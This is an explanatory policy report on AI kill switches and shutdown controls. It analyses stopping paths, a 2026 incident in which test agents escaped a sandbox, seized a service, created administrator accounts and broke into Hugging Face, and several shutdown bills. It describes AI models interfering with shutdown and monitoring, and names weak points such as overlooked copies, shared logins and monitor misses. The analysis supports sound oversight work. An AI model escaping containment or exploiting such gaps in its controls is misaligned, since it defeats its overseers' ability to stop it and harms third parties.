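| Cut network links | The agent's operator, data centre or network provider | Traffic across those links | Anything that needs only one side of the cut | Seconds to minutes | Firewalls and knowledge of every route |
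| Switch off chips or sites | The data centre's owner; a utility can cut only the grid supply | Everything on that hardware | Copies elsewhere, and sites with backup power | Minutes for the owner, much longer through a court | Knowing where the system is |

Blocking access is usually the easiest way to stop an AI system selectively. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then block the credentials the agent needs. The company says the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but this is a vendor's claim about its own product.

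Blocking one model doesn't always stop an agent's activity. According to *Kill switches for autonomous AI agents*, a gateway should be able to disable a faulty model or send its traffic to a different one. Redirecting traffic makes sense if the model is giving bad answers, but if the agent's task is the problem, the agent continues the task with the same credentials and a new model. Stopping inference jobs has a similar weakness, because the agent's program may keep retrying and resume when the service returns.

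Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) covers several of these paths in *Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI*, its interim guidance for organisations that run agents. It published the guidance on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC says these organisations should "always be able to 'pull the plug'" on an agent immediately, as quoted by Turner in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. It warns that stopping the agent's process may not be enough, and that staff may also need to quickly restrict the agent's network access and interrupt its link to the computers running the model.

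The NCSC also recommends running agents and models on separate infrastructure where possible. Operators can then cut the link between them, so that an agent gets no further instructions from its model even if nobody can find the agent's process.

How well cutting that link works depends on how the organisation has set up the network. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) lists the NCSC's four levels of network restriction. An agent has unrestricted internet access at level 1 and can reach only an approved list of destinations at level 2. At level 3 it can reach only the model's own service, so cutting that one connection removes all its network access. At level 4 it has no external access, and the model runs beside it in the same sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the agent. Level 4 is the safest in normal use, but it has no outside link to cut,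 so staff need another way to stop the agent.

The NCSC advises giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials. Heaton points out that staff can then see which agent did something odd and switch off only that one. If a hundred agents share one credential, revoking it stops all of them, so staff have a reason to hesitate. Short-lived credentials also provide some protection when nobody acts, much as a reactor's control rods go in when the power fails. They don't help if the agent can renew them itself.

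One way to stop an AI system is to cut its electrical power. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could do this quickly and lawfully if the system had escaped. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Cutting the grid supply might not work anyway, because on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. A data centre's owner can switch off the backup supply too, so cutting the power is much more likely to work when the owner cooperates.

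Some proposals would build the stop into the hardware. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches among possible data-centre controls. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid licence, Axios reports. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they need hardening against determined attempts to bypass them.

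### How a stop can be incomplete

Engineers design large services to survive events that resemble a shutdown. *Can't we just unplug it?* explains that they treat a single point of failure as a serious design flaw and plan for somebody pulling out a power cable. If a scheduler is set to keep 50 copies of a model running and staff kill ten, it treats them as failures and starts ten replacements, perhaps in another region. To stop the model, staff have to set the required number to zero in every scheduler that runs it. A drill that kills one copy and ends when that copy disappears would not reveal this problem.

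Staff can also miss a copy. If the safety function is to stop a model everywhere the developer runs it, the stops at different sites are complementary paths, so every one of them must work. Suppose a developer runs a model in 200 places, including test systems and internal tools, and a stop order has a 99 percent chance of working in each place, independently of the others. On average, two copies would keep running, and the chance of stopping all 200 would be only about 13 percent. For a 95 percent chance of stopping them all, each stop could fail no more than about 1 time in 3,900. Internal copies are probably the easiest to overlook, because they may not use the public gateway and few people may know about them.

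Even a complete stop doesn't undo what the system has already done. In an example from Gulf News, stopping an agent may not cancel a payment it has already instructed another system to make, and correcting a customer record is a separate job from preventing further changes to it. In the retailer's case, revoking the agent's access to the bank would block further payments, but only the bank could recall one already sent. Staff who see no new activity from the agent might therefore think the incident is over while other systems are still carrying out its earlier commands.

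Several paths may also share a weakness. Suppose staff sign in to the gateway, the scheduler and the network controls through one login service, which is down 1 in every 1,000 times they need it. They lose all three paths at least that often, however reliable each path is by itself. A list of three working paths would not show this common-cause failure.

Some AI models have interfered with shutdown or with the monitoring meant to trigger it, so the system under control can itself cause a fault. OpenAI now advises organisations to assume that models may attack the controls around them, and to use several controls that don't depend on one another. Calculations that assume random faults are less reliable in this setting. A valve is no more likely to rust because the other valves have failed, but a capable agent that keeps probing its surroundings is likely to find whichever path is weakest.

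### The June 2026 access cut-off

The US government unintentionally tested one of these paths when it ordered Anthropic to withhold two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order.

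Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, although the order concerned only some of them. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) attributes this to the difficulty of restricting use by nationality alone. A company can block an account in seconds, but only if it knows which accounts to block. Without that information, Anthropic could be certain of complying only by disabling the models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, so the cut-off was still selective by model.

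Bloomberg Government reported within about 24 hours of the order's arrival that access was off for everyone. The company complied but objected to the order. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that this did not justify recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people could use.

The episode is good evidence that a developer can withdraw a hosted model from the public within a day, even when it thinks the order is mistaken, but weaker evidence about stopping the model itself. Anthropic described removing users' access, which a company can do at the gateway while copies of the model stay loaded on its chips. Anthropic also hoped to restore the service as soon as possible, so it had no reason to destroy anything. The models were doing ordinary work for customers, so nothing was resisting the cut-off.

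### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

A harder demand came a few weeks later at OpenAI, which was testing the hacking abilities of an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol in a sandbox, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The agents escaped the sandbox, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later published a technical report with a detailed timeline, and hired outside firms, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings.

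OpenAI had a chance to stop the tests two weeks before the break-in. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents misusing an internal service. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the same service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. The responders took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Testing resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC on 8 July agents reached the internet again through a different weakness. Staff had revoked the credentials they knew about, but the model, the task and other routes were still in place.

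Hugging Face had to defend itself without knowing whose agents were attacking it. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code on one machine to having administrative control of several groups of machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company closed the entry point, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. These steps shut the agents out of its systems but could not stop them running. The day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Hugging Face could see the attack and OpenAI could have stopped it, but neither company knew until 20 July that they were dealing with the same agents, so CSET's question about where an incident comes from can take days to answer.

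A support system also failed during Hugging Face's response. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own computers, and it advises others to have one ready.

OpenAI's main response began on 19 July with an alert at 12:03 UTC about unusual activity inside its own research systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours later, and agents gained further access in the meantime. By 20 July OpenAI had also blocked anyone from starting the test again, which was necessary because stopping the current runs doesn't prevent new ones. In the first hours of that day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts and shut down six pieces of running software, all of which the models had created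 and would have remained if responders had only stopped the tests.

On 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models and locked the weights. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, they found and shut down the last known version, which had been getting little traffic. This is the overlooked internal copy from the earlier calculation, and the company had missed it despite searching for copies and having every reason to find them.

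OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt tests across the whole company by type of task, agent or workload. For its most severe alerts, it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and it expects them to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a mechanism to end tests automatically when nobody responds to an alert. Pausing work within an hour would be a large improvement on the previous five and a half hours, and short compared with the 13 hours in which the agents spread through Hugging Face.

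The rule also makes stopping the default, whereas in June responders needed a reason to stop the test. This change probably matters more than the speed. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in, but an earlier page would have achieved little if staff had again decided that the test didn't need to be stopped.

All of this depends on the monitor detecting a problem. Axios reports a test in which Anthropic ran its own monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor caught eight every time and missed 20 every time, so running it repeatedly can help only with the remaining 12. If a person has to order the stop and never receives an alert, it makes no difference how many of the five paths work.

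### Is a meaningful shutdown control possible?

Some people think an AI kill switch is a mistaken idea. Axios says that powerful AI systems run across many computers and there is "no single plug to pull". *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an officer of the software company ThoughtSpot, argues that large organisations run thousands of connected models, agents and services, and that shutting them all down to stop one agent could do more damage than the agent. It also reports that the British government rejected a proposed kill-switch law on the grounds that the country can't simply turn AI off and that blocking models at home would not stop people building or misusing them abroad.

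The point about disruption is a good argument against having only a blunt control. But the ThoughtSpot piece itself recommends knowing which credentials and network paths each agent can use, and being able to revoke an agent's access to one system without affecting the rest. In CSET's terms, that is a narrow kill switch. The piece also says that no emergency shutdown power would have prevented the OpenAI agents' behaviour. That may be true, but a shutdown control is meant to end an incident, and OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. Stopping the tests on 27 June, and keeping them stopped, would have prevented the break-in two weeks later.

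The government's objection about other countries is stronger, but it applies mainly to copies that the developer doesn't control. The think tank CEPA points out that when one company hosts a model, that company may have direct technical control over it that governments lack. Stopping such a model is laborious because no single switch turns it off, but the June cut-off shows that it is possible. Because OpenAI had never released its research models, it could go further after July by moving their weights into restricted storage, removing the copies from their original locations and starting to change the encryption keys.

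Once a developer has published its weights or had them stolen, it can't do any of this for copies on other people's computers. It can still shut down its own service, which may be worth doing if most users depend on it. The other copies can be stopped only through whoever runs the hardware. Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful in a middle case, where a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware that officials can identify. They list the difficulty of physically locating an AI agent as one way an order to cut power could fail. Licensed chips might help with copies that nobody can find, since a chip would stop when its licence ran out, wherever it was. But the countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to build the mechanism into all of them, and chips already in use without it would keep running.

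## What do AI laws and bills require of a shutdown capability?

In July 2026 OpenAI took ten days to find the last running copy of a model it was trying to stop. No US federal law requires developers to be able to stop their own models, let alone within a set time. Congress has several bills on the subject, California came close to passing a law in 2024, and the European Union has a narrower requirement.

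The table compares the four most detailed texts on five points that matter for a partly broken control: what the control must achieve, whether every listed action has to work, how fast the control must act, what proof the developer must give, and what happens when part of the control fails.

| Text and status | What the developer must be able to do | Must every action work? | Speed | Proof before an emergency | Partial fault |
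|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act: House bill, in committee | Stop inference, end user access, suspend chosen accounts, shut down | Apparently yes | No limit | None required | No violation if corrected within 30 days of discovery |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8: House bill | Obey an order to suspend or restrict a model | Whatever the order covers | Set in each order | None specific to shutdown | No provision |
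| California's SB 1047: vetoed in 2024 | Stop training, and every model and derivative it controls | Yes | "Promptly" | Yearly outside audit | No provision |
| EU AI Act, Article 14: law since 2024, with a later start for this duty | Let people halt a high-risk system in a safe state | One procedure is enough | No limit | Assessment before sale | Immediate correction if the system doesn't conform |

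### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced this bill on 23 July 2026. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

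The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

The text from the U.S. House of Representatives leaves the shutdown duty to a rule, which the Secretary of Homeland Security has 90 days to write. The rule must require companies to "maintain a technical capability" to stop inference, end user access, suspend a risky account, user or pattern of use, and shut the technology down.

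The list contains no "or", so a company presumably needs all four capabilities. In June, Anthropic could withdraw two models from everyone but not from foreign nationals alone. A company that can only block everyone has the second capability but not the third, even though blocking everyone would also stop the risky account.

The bill doesn't cover cases where a company has more than one way to carry out an action and one of them fails. Suppose a company can end user access either at its gateway or by cancelling every customer's key, and the gateway control breaks. The company can still cancel the keys, so it seems to have kept the capability. But the bill has no test for how reliable the remaining method must be, or for whether the same fault might have affected it.

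It also doesn't define "stop inference" or "shut down", and the difference isn't obvious. Shutting down might mean stopping training runs as well as inference, or unloading the model from every chip. It can't mean deleting the model, because a company that receives an emergency order must preserve the weights. The list leaves out revoking an agent's credentials and cutting its network links, so a company could carry out all four actions while the agent's program still had open sessions in other companies' systems.

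When writing the rule, the Secretary must consider measures milder than a shutdown but doesn't have to adopt them. They include slowing a model's output, limiting its computing power, disabling one of its abilities, and moving operations that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Milder options would give staff less reason to hesitate, but each would be another capability that could break.

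None of the four actions has a time limit. After an emergency order, a company must confirm "as soon as practicable" that it has complied. A company must also report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, which is longer than OpenAI's whole response took in July.

The bill's biggest gap is probably that companies wouldn't have to test their shutdown controls or report that they work. The Secretary would have 180 days to publish standards for shutting down AI systems, but these are voluntary and could appear three months after the binding rule. The Secretary could also subpoena documents and investigate suspected faults. But the bill requires a check only after an emergency order, once the company says it has complied.

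The bill closes only part of the gap in the law on AI shutdown, because a company could have a broken shutdown control for years without anyone having to find out. A supporter quoted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office said that no law guarantees that AI companies "can actually shut a system down", and that the bill closes this gap. Similarly, nobody had to test the deadman system on an offshore blowout preventer before 2010, and both of the Deepwater Horizon's control pods turned out to have faults.

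### Would the bill have applied to the Hugging Face incident?

The Secretary could order a company to act only after a "covered incident" that occurred "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Covered incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitor, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in economic damage.

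Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The draft bill is date-stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role, so its drafters probably didn't have this case in mind.

The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. The agents had escaped from theirs, which is a good argument that the exception shouldn't apply. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could have argued that its test was still running. It is also unclear whether the bill covers unreleased models, because the definition of a covered system depends only on its development cost, but a company is covered only if it makes "such technology" available to others. The sponsors could remove most of this doubt by stating that the exception ends when a test affects anyone else's systems.

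Rep. Ted Lieu said the bill as written wouldn't affect models that people can download and run themselves, according to an article on his office's website.

### The 30-day correction clause

Under the bill's compliance clause, a trivial breach or one caused by a "technical defect" doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery.

Suppose a company discovers on 1 March that it can no longer suspend individual accounts, which is one of the four required capabilities. If it repairs the fault by 31 March, it has committed no violation. If it misses that date, the Secretary can impose a penalty of up to $2 million for each day of the violation. If those days are counted from discovery, the penalty for a repair on 1 April could reach $62 million. The company therefore has a strong reason to meet the deadline but much less reason to finish early.

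A $2 million penalty isn't trivial for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, because it is more than the company earns from its covered systems in a day. The Secretary must consider good faith and voluntary disclosure, which could reduce the penalty.

The clause resembles an allowed outage time but lacks most of the conditions that other industries attach to one. A company gets the same 30 days whether it has lost one of the four capabilities or all of them. Reactor licences typically allow a few days to repair one of two safety trains and may allow no repair period if both fail.

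During the 30 days, an AI company wouldn't have to tell the government about the defect, provide a substitute or limit its use of the model. For example, a company that couldn't suspend accounts could keep adding new ones. By contrast, an airline with broken de-icing equipment may have to keep the aircraft out of ice.

There is also no limit on total downtime. If a company had four separate defects in a year, each disabling the same capability for 30 days, that capability would be unavailable for 120 days. If emergencies came at random, it would be unavailable for about a third of them, and the company would still not be in violation.

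Those figures start from discovery, so they exclude the time before anyone knows about the defect. With a yearly test, a hidden defect lasts six months on average before anyone finds it, and the company then has another 30 days. Without tests, the discovery might come during an emergency. The bill also doesn't specify whose discovery counts. An engineer might report a problem weeks before the company's lawyers agree that it is a defect.

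Read literally, the clause even applies to violations of emergency orders, because it covers any violation of the section of law that contains the power to issue them. Suppose a company is ordered to stop a model, finds that one data centre doesn't respond, and repairs the fault 25 days later. The penalty for disobeying an order is up to $20 million a day, or up to $500 million over that period, but the company could argue that it owed nothing. The Secretary might answer that failing to obey an order isn't a technical defect. Excluding emergency orders from the clause would be safer than leaving a court to decide.

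A correction period of some kind still makes sense. Software controls can fail briefly for ordinary reasons, and without the clause a company might face a penalty because its login service was down for an hour. It might also avoid looking for faults if every fault it found counted as a violation. The clause lets a company test as often as it likes without being penalized for faults it finds and fixes in time. However, the bill doesn't require any tests in return for this protection.

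### What California meant by a "full shutdown"

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, had already defined shutdown more precisely. It defined a "full shutdown" as stopping three things: the training of a covered model, any covered model that the developer controls, and all derivatives of that model that the developer controls. Before training began, the bill required the developer to have the capability to carry out a full shutdown promptly. It also required operators of large computing clusters to have a similar capability for the resources their customers used.

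The word "all" makes this stricter than the federal bill, because a developer that misses one copy hasn't carried out a full shutdown. In the earlier example of a model running in 200 places, the developer would usually fail this test. The duty remains achievable because it covers only models under the developer's control.

SB 1047 would have required developers to describe in advance the conditions under which they would order a full shutdown. From 2026, they would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. This would have given more assurance than the federal bill does, although an auditor could have checked documents without ever watching a shutdown. The bill set no time limit for "promptly" and, like the federal bill, had no test for whether a control with some broken paths was still operable.

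Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether people used them in high-risk settings. This objection concerns which systems the bill covered and largely doesn't address its definition of shutdown. California returned to the subject in 2026 with an executive order and an expert report.

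### Orders to stop under the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the government order a suspension but would not explicitly require developers to be ready for one. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced it in July. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

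Under section 8, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model evading its developer's control.

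A provisional order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Each order must include a timeline for compliance, so the required speed would depend on the case.

An order could also apply only to certain people, purposes or means of access, so it could demand the kind of selective cut-off that Anthropic couldn't manage in June. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. To obey, a developer would need a record of which models came from which and a list of running copies.

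A developer might not learn that its control was broken until an order arrived. Violations carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and section 8 has no correction period, so the same 25-day repair that might lead to no penalty under the AI Kill Switch Act could lead to penalties of up to $250 million here. The threat of these penalties gives developers an indirect reason to maintain their controls, but it does little about faults they don't know they have. People who wilfully break an order could go to prison for up to 10 years, though an unknown fault presumably wouldn't count as wilful.

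The Act also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and have an outside auditor check each year that they follow it. The framework must explain how the developer responds to critical safety incidents, but shutdown isn't on the list of required contents. Because the auditor checks each developer against its own framework, a developer that made only a vague promise about shutdown would face an easier audit than one that promised to stop any model within an hour.

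Under one provision, the Secretary may make an order depend on whether specified safeguards are present, and so could forbid a developer to run a model whenever its shutdown control was inoperable. Such an order would work much like a limiting condition for operation in a reactor licence, except that a reactor's conditions apply from the start, while the Secretary would first need evidence of an imminent catastrophe.

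As introduced, the Act would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. A state could probably still require a shutdown capability, but perhaps not an independent test of it. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would keep state laws that are more protective, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no new bill text had followed.

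### The AI Emergency Button Act

On 16 September 2026 Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy described the bill as requiring a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. The model's developer, not the government, would be responsible for using the switch.

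Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, arguing that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, and that an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul offered to set up a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards, but Kennedy refused because another study could cause delay. The objection blocked the shortcut, but the Senate could still take up the bill in the usual way.

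The House bill's cost and revenue thresholds would exclude most makers of medical software, which partly answers Paul's question about coverage. But a prescription tool built on a large developer's model could still stop working when the developer shut that model down. A study could help determine what such tools should do then, but Congress could require developers to test their existing controls without waiting for it.

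Kennedy's description also doesn't define what counts as having a kill switch. A developer could plausibly claim to have a kill switch even if only one of its three shutdown paths worked, or if the switch had never been tested.

### Bills on agents and resistance to shutdown

The Stop Rogue AI Act is aimed at organisations that have AI agents in their networks, such as the retailer in the earlier invoice example. Its sponsors are Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to publish standards, guidelines and best practices. Crowell & Moring add that the standards would include "defense in depth", meaning several layers of security.

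*Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, says the bill was introduced on 9 September and that its sponsors want organisations to be able to see and stop dangerous agents. It says most organisations can't reliably tell how many unauthorised agents they have or what those agents can reach. A complete list would help with overlooked copies and credentials. NIST standards could also specify stopping times and tests, which the AI Kill Switch Act leaves out, but no one would have to follow those standards unless a law or contract required it.

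A September bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would restrict the AI system itself. According to Sanders's office, it would ban systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. The ban addresses a weakness of the other bills, since a model may be able to defeat even a well-maintained control. But it would be hard to prove that a model lacked this ability if it could recognise when it was being tested.

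Congress doesn't seem close to passing any of these bills. Democrats will control it from January, and some Republicans may support new rules, but President Trump has resisted measures that might slow the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In September he and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord that relies mainly on voluntary measures, including safety assessments by internal and external auditors. The accord doesn't legally require the developers that signed it to keep a shutdown control working.

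### Europe's stop button

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a shutdown capability only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. Under Article 14, a provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", and the system must then halt in a safe state.

The US bills do not include the requirement for a safe state. Stopping an agent halfway through a series of payments, for example, could leave only some suppliers paid. To reach a safe state, the system might have to finish the current payment, block the next one and record where it stopped. A button that cut off the model immediately might therefore not meet the requirement, even if it worked perfectly.

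One working procedure is enough to satisfy Article 14, which sets no time limit and applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust, but doesn't require a second way to stop it. Providers must have a system assessed against the rules before they sell it, but in most of the Act's listed high-risk areas they can do the assessment themselves.

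Providers that have reason to think a system they have sold doesn't conform must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. This is stricter than the AI Kill Switch Act, which allows 30 days for correction, but it may not cover every broken stop button. Article 14 concerns how the provider designs the system, so a button that breaks later at one customer's site doesn't necessarily make the design non-compliant. The customer has separate duties to monitor the system and to suspend its use if it may present a serious risk.

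These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk uses, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards were late, including a draft standard on human oversight that could define an adequate stop procedure in more detail.

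A different part of the Act covers general-purpose models, and it has no stop-button requirement. The Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. But as with the FRONTIER Act, that power doesn't establish beforehand that the provider's controls work.

### Britain's refusal

The British government refused a proposed AI shutdown amendment in 2026, partly because blocking models in Britain wouldn't stop their misuse abroad. That reason doesn't rule out a narrower requirement that companies be able to stop the models they run themselves.

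The National Cyber Security Centre's August guidance is only advice, but it is more specific about stopping agents than the American bills are. An organisation that followed it could check separately whether it can stop an agent's process, cut off its network access and cut off its link to the model, and so know which had failed.

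## How would these tests judge an AI shutdown control with some paths broken?

The developer in this invented example serves one model to customers from data centres in four regions, A to D. Inside the company, 400 agents use copies of the same model, spread across all four regions, to write code and pay suppliers. The figures are fictional too. Staff have five paths for stopping the model:

- The gateway can block one customer or all of them within 2 minutes. The internal agents don't go through it.
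- The scheduler can stop every copy in regions A, B and C within 5 minutes. In region D its stop command fails.
- An automatic tool used to revoke all 400 agents' credentials in 1 minute. It has broken, and staff now revoke 10 a minute by hand, which takes 40 minutes.
- Network controls can cut off a region within 10 minutes, along with every other service the developer runs there. Agents inside the region can still reach the copies of the model beside them.
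- Cutting the power stops everything in a region. A cloud company owns the building in region D and needs 90 minutes to do it.

The gateway and the scheduler share one login service, which is working today. The other controls have separate logins.

### What has to be specified first

Nobody can tell yet whether this control is operable, because "stop the model" could mean several things. Someone first has to specify which system must stop, how fast, what safe state it must reach, which faults or attacks the control must withstand, and what harm to others it must avoid. The table specifies these requirements for two jobs the developer might want the control to do.

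| Point to specify | Customer cut-off | Complete stop |
|---|---|---|
| What must stop | Every customer's use of the model | Every copy of the model, and every agent's access to tools |
| Time limit, counted from the order | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Safe state | No new answers reach customers | No copies running, no working credentials, unfinished payments on hold, logs and weights intact |
| Faults and attacks to withstand | Ordinary faults | Ordinary faults |
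| Harm to avoid | Interrupting other services | Interrupting other services |

The choice of system matters because the developer could cut off every customer while its own agents kept running. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) lists six places where someone can halt a running agent, from the model to the power supply. He adds that the July incident at OpenAI revealed another, the shared software repository through which the escaped agents sent one another messages. A specification can also cover only copies the developer can reach. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* calls shutdown relatively straightforward inside data centres and much harder once a system has spread to personal computers.

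The table counts time from the shutdown order. OpenAI's current targets allow up to 30 minutes to alert staff after a monitor detects trouble, and another 30 for staff to rule out a false alarm. Counted from detection, revoking the credentials by hand could therefore take 100 minutes. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control partly by whether people can still halt an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. On that definition, the time limit should depend on how quickly the agents could do damage, which may be much faster than staff can work.

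The safe state is probably the hardest point to specify. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and policies on AI and found that none defines a safe state. He notes that cutting the power can corrupt the logs that investigators need. The order of actions also matters. If staff cut region A off from the network first, the scheduler's stop command might no longer reach it.

Finally, the limit on harm determines which paths count. Network isolation would be a good backup for the customer cut-off if the developer were willing to interrupt its other services. The developer might accept that interruption in a severe incident, but it should decide this beforehand and write a separate specification for it.

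### Applying the five tests

The customer cut-off passes the nuclear functional test because the gateway needs only 2 minutes and its login service is working. The cut-off is degraded, however, because the scheduler can no longer back it up in region D. The complete stop is inoperable because copies in region D would keep running and a quarter of the agents' credentials would still work after 30 minutes. Either fault alone would make it inoperable.

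If the developer relaxed the limit to 60 minutes, staff could revoke the credentials in time, though they would need training and written procedures before anyone relied on them. The developer would still have to deal with region D. The NRC's points to consider also include whether similar equipment has the same fault. If region D's command broke because that region received a software update first, the commands in the other three regions may soon break too.

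The single-failure test gives a worse result. One outage of the login service would disable both the gateway and the scheduler, leaving only methods that interrupt other services. The customer cut-off therefore fails the test, and would have failed it even before any paths broke. The complete stop also fails, because it needs the scheduler in every region and the revocation of every credential, and losing any one of these defeats it. But the NRC applies its guidance on single failures only where a plant's licensing basis requires redundancy, and no one has imposed such a requirement on this developer.

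The probabilistic test needs more numbers. Suppose the developer's target is to fail on no more than 1 demand in 100. The login service is down on 1 demand in 1,000, the gateway fails for other reasons on 1 in 200, and the scheduler's command normally fails on 1 in 100 in each region. To replace the gateway, the scheduler has to work in all four regions, so it fails on about 4 percent of demands. With everything in repair, the customer cut-off fails if the login service is down, or if the gateway and the scheduler both fail:

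0.001 + (0.005 × 0.04) = 0.0012, or about 1 demand in 830.

With region D's command broken, the scheduler can't replace the gateway at all:

0.001 + 0.005 = 0.006, or about 1 demand in 170.

The customer cut-off is now five times as likely to fail, but it still meets the target. The complete stop is certain to fail while the faults last, and it would miss the target even after repairs. If the automatic revocation tool fails on 1 percent of demands, adding the scheduler's 4 percent and the login service's 0.1 percent gives a total failure rate of about 5 percent, or 1 demand in 20.

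Under the allowed-outage approach, what the developer may do during repairs depends on whether a control has lost only a backup or its whole function. No regulator has set repair times for AI shutdown controls, so any figure has to come from another industry. The customer cut-off has lost a backup but still works, much like a reactor with one diesel generator out of service, for which the 1980 model licence allowed 72 hours. The complete stop has lost its function, and reactor owners may get no repair period for that. The developer should therefore pause the internal agents or find a compensatory measure that restores the complete stop.

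Staff could take such a measure here by moving the model out of region D, shutting its machines down one by one because the stop command doesn't work. That might take a day, which is acceptable before an emergency but not during one. They could also cut the number of agents to 250, so that revoking all their credentials by hand would take 25 minutes. Perez describes a partial precedent from August 2026. OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the company's highest risk level for hacking ability, so it paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls but continued developing the model.

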